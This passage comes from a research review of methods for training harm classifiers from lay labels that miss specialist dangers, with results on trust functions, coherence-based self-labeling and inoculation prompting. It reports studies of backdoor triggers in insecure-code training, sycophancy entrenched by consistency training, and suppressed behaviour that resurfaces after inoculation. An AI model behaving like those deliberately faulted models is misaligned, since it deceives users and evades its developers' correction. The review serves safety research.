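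The labeler's false alarms can hide this shortfall. If it also flags 2% of the harmless requests, the share it flags rises to 11.4%, which happens to be large enough. The shortfall is much larger in a specialist filter. If 1,000 chemistry requests include 100 plain harms and 100 expert-only harms, the same labeler would flag 95 of the plain harms and 10 of the expert-only ones. That is 10.5% of the requests, when 20% are harmful. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen chemistry requests would give a better estimate.

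Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding student models for giving the same verdict on reworded versions of an input, and found no improvement on the language datasets they checked. The idea may still be worth testing on requests that use obscure chemical names, because a layperson would correctly label the same request if it used the street name.

### Discarding doubtful labels

A developer could instead remove the labels most likely to be wrong. The simplest filter relies on the labeler's confidence. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the labeler was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when their accuracy was 70% to 80%.

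This filter could leave a worse set of labels for harms that only experts can see. Laypeople are usually confident that requests involving these harms are harmless, so the filter keeps their wrong labels. It is more likely to drop hesitant labels on borderline requests, where the layperson at least noticed a possible harm.

Trust functions replace the labeler's confidence with a learned estimate of whether its label is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small language model as the labeler. They record its internal state at the last token of each answer and train a small neural network to predict from that state whether the answer is right. This training requires a source dataset with correct labels. They then use the network to score the labeler's answers to new questions, without using correct labels, and train the student on the highest-scoring answers.

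For general knowledge, the network was trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used on five other question sets. The table shows the average accuracy of two students. The labeler for OLMo2-13B scored 43.1%, and the one for Qwen3-14B scored 52.6%.

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labeler most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
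| Two labelers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The chess results were less consistent. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on correct ones, while OLMo2-13B solved 41.5% and 54.5%, respectively.

To detect a lay labeler's mistakes on specialist harms, a trust function would need source examples that contain such mistakes. If the source contains only ordinary requests, the function may learn to treat lay verdicts on dry technical questions as reliable. Expert-labeled medical requests could perhaps serve as the source for a trust function used on chemistry requests. The trust functions transferred to new question sets in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

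The network also depends on the labeler's internal states. If a small model has learned some chemistry, its states may contain information about the danger that it didn't use in its labels, and the network could detect it. This won't work if the model never learned the chemistry, or if the labeler is a layperson, whose internal states can't be read this way. For human labels, a developer could try reading the strong student's states instead, but that would be a new method and would need its own test.

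Even a perfect filter would remove the wrong labels without correcting them. The student would then be like the removed-cases version described earlier, which can fail because nothing in its training requires chemistry. Trust functions may make this worse, since in chess they favored the easier puzzles.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use a small set of correct labels to choose the cut-off score. If a share r of the n checked labels above a cut-off is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most:

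r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 150 checked labels, no errors among them and δ at 5%, the limit is 10%. But this limit applies to the average label. The labeler's 90 errors on expert-only harms are 0.9% of all labels in the example, so a training set could easily pass this check with all 90 still in it. To catch them, the check would have to cover each specialist field separately.

### Using several labelers

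A majority vote among several laypeople would catch fewer of the expert-only harms than one layperson would. Suppose five laypeople each flag 10% of these harms, independently. At least three of them would flag the same harm less than 1% of the time. If one flag were enough to label a request harmful, they would catch 41% of the harms, but if each also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless requests, together they would flag almost 10% of them. Real laypeople would catch fewer than 41% of the harms, because they tend to lack the same knowledge.

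Comparing labels shows how the labelers' errors differ, but not what error they share. Suppose two labelers rate the danger of a request at 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are nearly right if the true value is 0.15 and badly wrong if it is 0.95, but their ratings differ by 0.1 either way. Li and Cai show more generally that if the truth moves by some amount and every labeler's error moves by the opposite amount, the labels stay the same. Some methods estimate each labeler's reliability from agreement, but they assume that labelers err independently, and a shared lack of training violates that assumption.

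Labelers with different expertise are more useful than labelers with the same expertise. If a chemist, a pharmacist and a specialist in elder abuse label the same requests, the chemist may be the only one who correctly labels a request harmful, and a majority vote would overrule that label. It makes more sense to give each specialist the final say in their own field, or to review every disagreement. Harms outside all three fields would still be missed. Someone also has to recognize which field a request belongs to, and it may not occur to anyone to send a nephew's affectionate messages to the specialist in elder abuse.

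Choosing labelers by overall accuracy can exclude the labeler who is needed. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, weighting supervisors by their own errors can make the avoidable part of the student's error arbitrarily larger than it would be under the best weighting. Similarly, a chemist who makes careless mistakes on ordinary requests might score below a careful layperson overall and still be the better labeler, because training removes random mistakes more easily than the layperson's blind spots.

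### What a few expert labels add

Li and Cai also ask how much a small number of correct labels can add. Without any, a rule for deciding whether a student will improve on its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two lookalike situations described earlier. The missing information is small, however. With m weak supervisors, the best way to combine their labels depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, no matter how many features the student has. If n correct labels are available, the expected extra error from an imperfect combination is roughly:

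σ² × d / n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the correct labels, and d is at most m − 1. With three supervisors and 200 correct labels, the extra error is at most about 1% of σ².

In their simulations, 100 to 110 correct labels were enough to judge correctly 90% of the time whether the student would improve on its supervisors, as long as all the cases were really the same. When the cases were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 cases to 749 for 256.

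These results are more encouraging for a developer choosing between labelers than for one whose labelers all miss the same harms. In this theory, combining weak labels with a few correct ones works well when the best combination of weak labels already captures most of what the student should learn, which no combination of lay labels does for harms only experts can see. The theory covers only linear students, and all the experiments are synthetic.

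Random selection is a poor way to find rare harms. Li and Cai show that, without noise, a kind of case that makes up a share p of the data contributes this much to the worst-case error:

p × B² × (1 − p)ⁿ

B limits how large the correct values can be on such cases. If p is the share of requests that are such cases, (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that n random labels include none of them. If one kind of chemical harm makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, 500 random expert labels have a 61% chance of including no examples of it.

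### Which requests to send to experts

Experts can find missed harms more efficiently by reviewing the requests that the labeler permits but the student flags before training. In the example, the labeler permits 9,040 requests, including 90 expert-only harms and 50 plain ones. Suppose the untrained student flags 40 of these expert-only harms, 45 of the plain harms and 3% of the harmless requests. Experts would then have 352 requests to review, and about 1 in 9 would be an expert-only harm, compared with 1 in 100 among all the requests the labeler permitted. The student has to classify the requests before it is trained on the weak labels, because training may remove the disagreement.

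This leaves the 50 expert-only harms that both the labeler and the student permitted. Several other signs could help to find them:

- The request contains a synonym or code for a regulated substance.
- The student permits the request but mentions a hazard when asked what the substance or procedure is for.
- The student flagged the request early in training and later stopped flagging it.

A search for regulated names would miss the routine reaction, but the student's answers to factual questions might reveal it. Experts should also review a random sample of the technical requests that show none of these signs. If they find no harm in 300 of them, the true rate of harm among such requests is probably below 1%.

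Adding the corrected labels to the training set may not be enough. If experts correct 40 of the labeler's 90 errors on the 100 expert-only harms, half of those harms will have the right label. A student that can tell which harms laypeople miss would then give each of them a 50% probability of being harmful, so its verdicts would be borderline. Counting each expert label three times raises the probability to 130/180, or 72%. The developer could also drop the lay labels on technical requests that no expert has checked. Either way, the developer has to keep some expert labels out of training to test the result.

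### Letting the student produce the labels

If the student knows more than the labeler, a developer could ignore the weak labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model:

score = weight × (sum of log P(label | example, all other labels)) − number of contradictions

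The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the other labels. An example of a contradiction is labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck early. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

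One of Wen and colleagues' tests suits this question well because people are bad at the task, which is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators labeled a sample of the test pairs and were right about 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, matching a model trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used this method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding.

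The method fails if the concept isn't salient to the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun wasn't part of its concept of a good poem.

Harm is certainly a salient concept for a language model, but it has more than one version. A chemist's verdicts and a layperson's are each coherent, and the chemist's don't score higher. The blog result gives some hope that the model would use its superior knowledge, although that task had no obvious rival concept.

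Another difficulty is that a model can predict labels perfectly if they are all the same. The rule against contradictions prevents this when the model compares two answers, because they can't both be better than each other. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the search almost always gave every example the same label without the rule. The rule doesn't apply to requests judged one at a time, because any number of them can be permissible. To use it, the student would have to compare requests by how dangerous they are, and the developer would still have to decide where in the ranking harm begins.

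### Stress tests with rare harms

The harder datasets in Canavan and colleagues' February 2026 paper show what can go wrong. The team tested several kinds of probe trained without labels and, in place of internal coherence maximization, a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. In one test, the methods had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones, given training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

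When half the examples were safe, the best results on Llama-3.1-8B included an AUROC of 0.75. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that learned from the examples exceeded 0.75 on either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter model. The same limit may apply to the running example, where expert-only harms are 1% of requests.

Other tests included a prominent pattern that the methods could follow instead of the truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Similarly, a method meant to identify what a chemist would consider harmful could instead identify what sounds dangerous or what a layperson would object to, and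 the developer wouldn't notice without expert labels for comparison.

Training a model to agree with itself can also strengthen its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks and emergent misalignment. But they usually made sycophancy worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Faults that the models had learned from a false pattern in the data hardly changed on average.

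Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. A student that has learned to approve every technical request has a very stable fault. A developer who wants to use the student's own judgment is therefore safer collecting it before training the student on the weak labels.

### Training on cases the labeler gets right

Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels on easy cases and relies on the student model to generalize to hard ones. Here the easy cases would be obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests, which laypeople label well.

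In the command test, this approach did best on the larger model. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it still ranked malicious commands above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with only 0.67 on the smaller model. The rarity of malicious commands made no difference because the probe never used the unlabeled examples. Adding those examples to its training, or combining many probes, helped with some of the challenges but not reliably.

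The probe's AUROC of 0.87 is too low for final verdicts on rare harms. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80 of the 100 expert-only harms would also mean flagging about 23% of the harmless requests, or roughly 2,000. The probe would be more useful for deciding what experts should check first.

Training on easy examples may improve a model only up to a certain level of difficulty. When Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles with difficulty ratings below 900 or 1,200, the models often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or more, but not on the hardest ones. Similarly, a student model trained on obvious harms might learn to flag a thinly disguised request but still approve a harmful reaction that looks routine.

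### Telling the student about the labeler

A developer can also describe the labels to the student during training. The best-tested version is inoculation prompting, where the training examples include an added instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behavior. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique in four settings, one of which resembles a labeler's blind spot. Llama 3 8B was trained to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews on data where all reviews that mentioned ambiance were positive and all others were not. The test data reversed this pattern. The model regained most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern when it was told during training that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and an instruction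 about the wrong category did much worse.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. With log loss, the pressure from a label is proportional to the gap between the label and the student's prediction. If the student gives an expert-only harm an 87% probability and the label is 0, the gap is 0.87. If the student is told that the labeler has no training in chemistry and therefore predicts a "harmful" label with a probability of only 10%, the gap is 0.10.

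If this explanation is right, the approach should work best for a student that can predict what laypeople miss, which is also the student most likely to copy them. Tan and colleagues report a result that supports this explanation. An instruction that depended on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

Researchers may not need to know which labels are wrong. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on secure and insecure code, with a secret trigger in the prompts for the insecure code. In every example, they told the model that it was evil only when a prompt contained "an unusual token". This largely stopped the trigger from working, even though the instruction didn't name it. But the instruction has to describe the right fault. Telling models during training that they were malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code,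 although they still wrote insecure code once the instruction was removed. A general instruction might therefore keep wrong chemistry labels from affecting how a model judges other harms, without correcting its verdicts on chemistry.

Wichers and colleagues also found that replacing "behave" with "respond" in one instruction made the method much less effective, and early experiments suggested that the protection fades with longer training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method would work in reinforcement learning with a reward model.

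The unwanted behavior can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led models to identify as Hitler. Inoculated models never did so without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the researchers restored the inoculation instruction. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the instruction produces. With lay labels, a user who writes "I'm not a chemist, but..." might therefore unintentionally bring back the layperson's verdict.

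Mixing in some correct examples without the inoculation instruction may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares ways of handling a clean subset that makes up 5% of the data. Giving these examples an ordinary prompt instead of the instruction reduced the unwanted trait on average across six settings and preserved more of the wanted trait. Using varied ordinary prompts reduced the unwanted trait further on average, but the added benefit was uncertain for dangerous medical advice.

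Applying this to harmlessness labels is still a proposal. The lay labels would come with a statement such as "These verdicts are from someone without scientific training, who often misses specialist dangers", and the expert labels would come with a normal prompt. Once deployed, the student would see only the normal prompt. Researchers would need to compare the statement's effect with that of an equally long one that doesn't mention the labeler, and then check whether the student goes back to giving lay verdicts when users mention their own inexperience.

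Another proposal is to use written safety rules. A developer could instruct the student to judge requests as a qualified specialist would. Wen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, using their method to label which of two answers follows a written rule more closely. The stress tests give reason for caution, because the prompt for the political statements asked for factual correctness and most methods sorted them by something else.

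### Comparison of the methods

The last column of the table is a prediction for a labeler who is confidently wrong about a rare kind of harm.

| Method | What it needs | Evidence so far | Likely effect on the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | A student that already leans toward the right verdict, and the true share of harmful requests | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% on language tasks | Protects correct verdicts but can reinforce wrong ones |
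| Filtering by confidence | A labeler who hesitates when wrong | Helped only with very inaccurate labels | Keeps the worst errors |
| Trust functions | Examples of the labeler's specialist errors | Close to correct labels in general knowledge, mixed in chess | Removes familiar kinds of error but adds no correct labels |
| Several labelers | Different expertise | Agreement between two small models gave mixed results | Helps only in fields that one of them knows |
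| Expert labels on disagreements | Specialists' time, and a student that flags some of the harms before training | Theory for linear students; this way of choosing requests is untested here | Corrects the harms that the student suspects |
| Internal coherence maximization | An expert's idea of harm that is salient to the student | 80% accuracy where people reached about 60% | Uncertain, and related methods did poorly when harms were rare |
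| Easy-to-hard training | Correct labels on plain cases | AUROC of 0.87 on malicious commands with the larger model | Helps to choose requests for expert review |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the labeler's mistake | Restored most of the accuracy lost to a false pattern in reviews | Promising but untested, and the lay verdicts may return |
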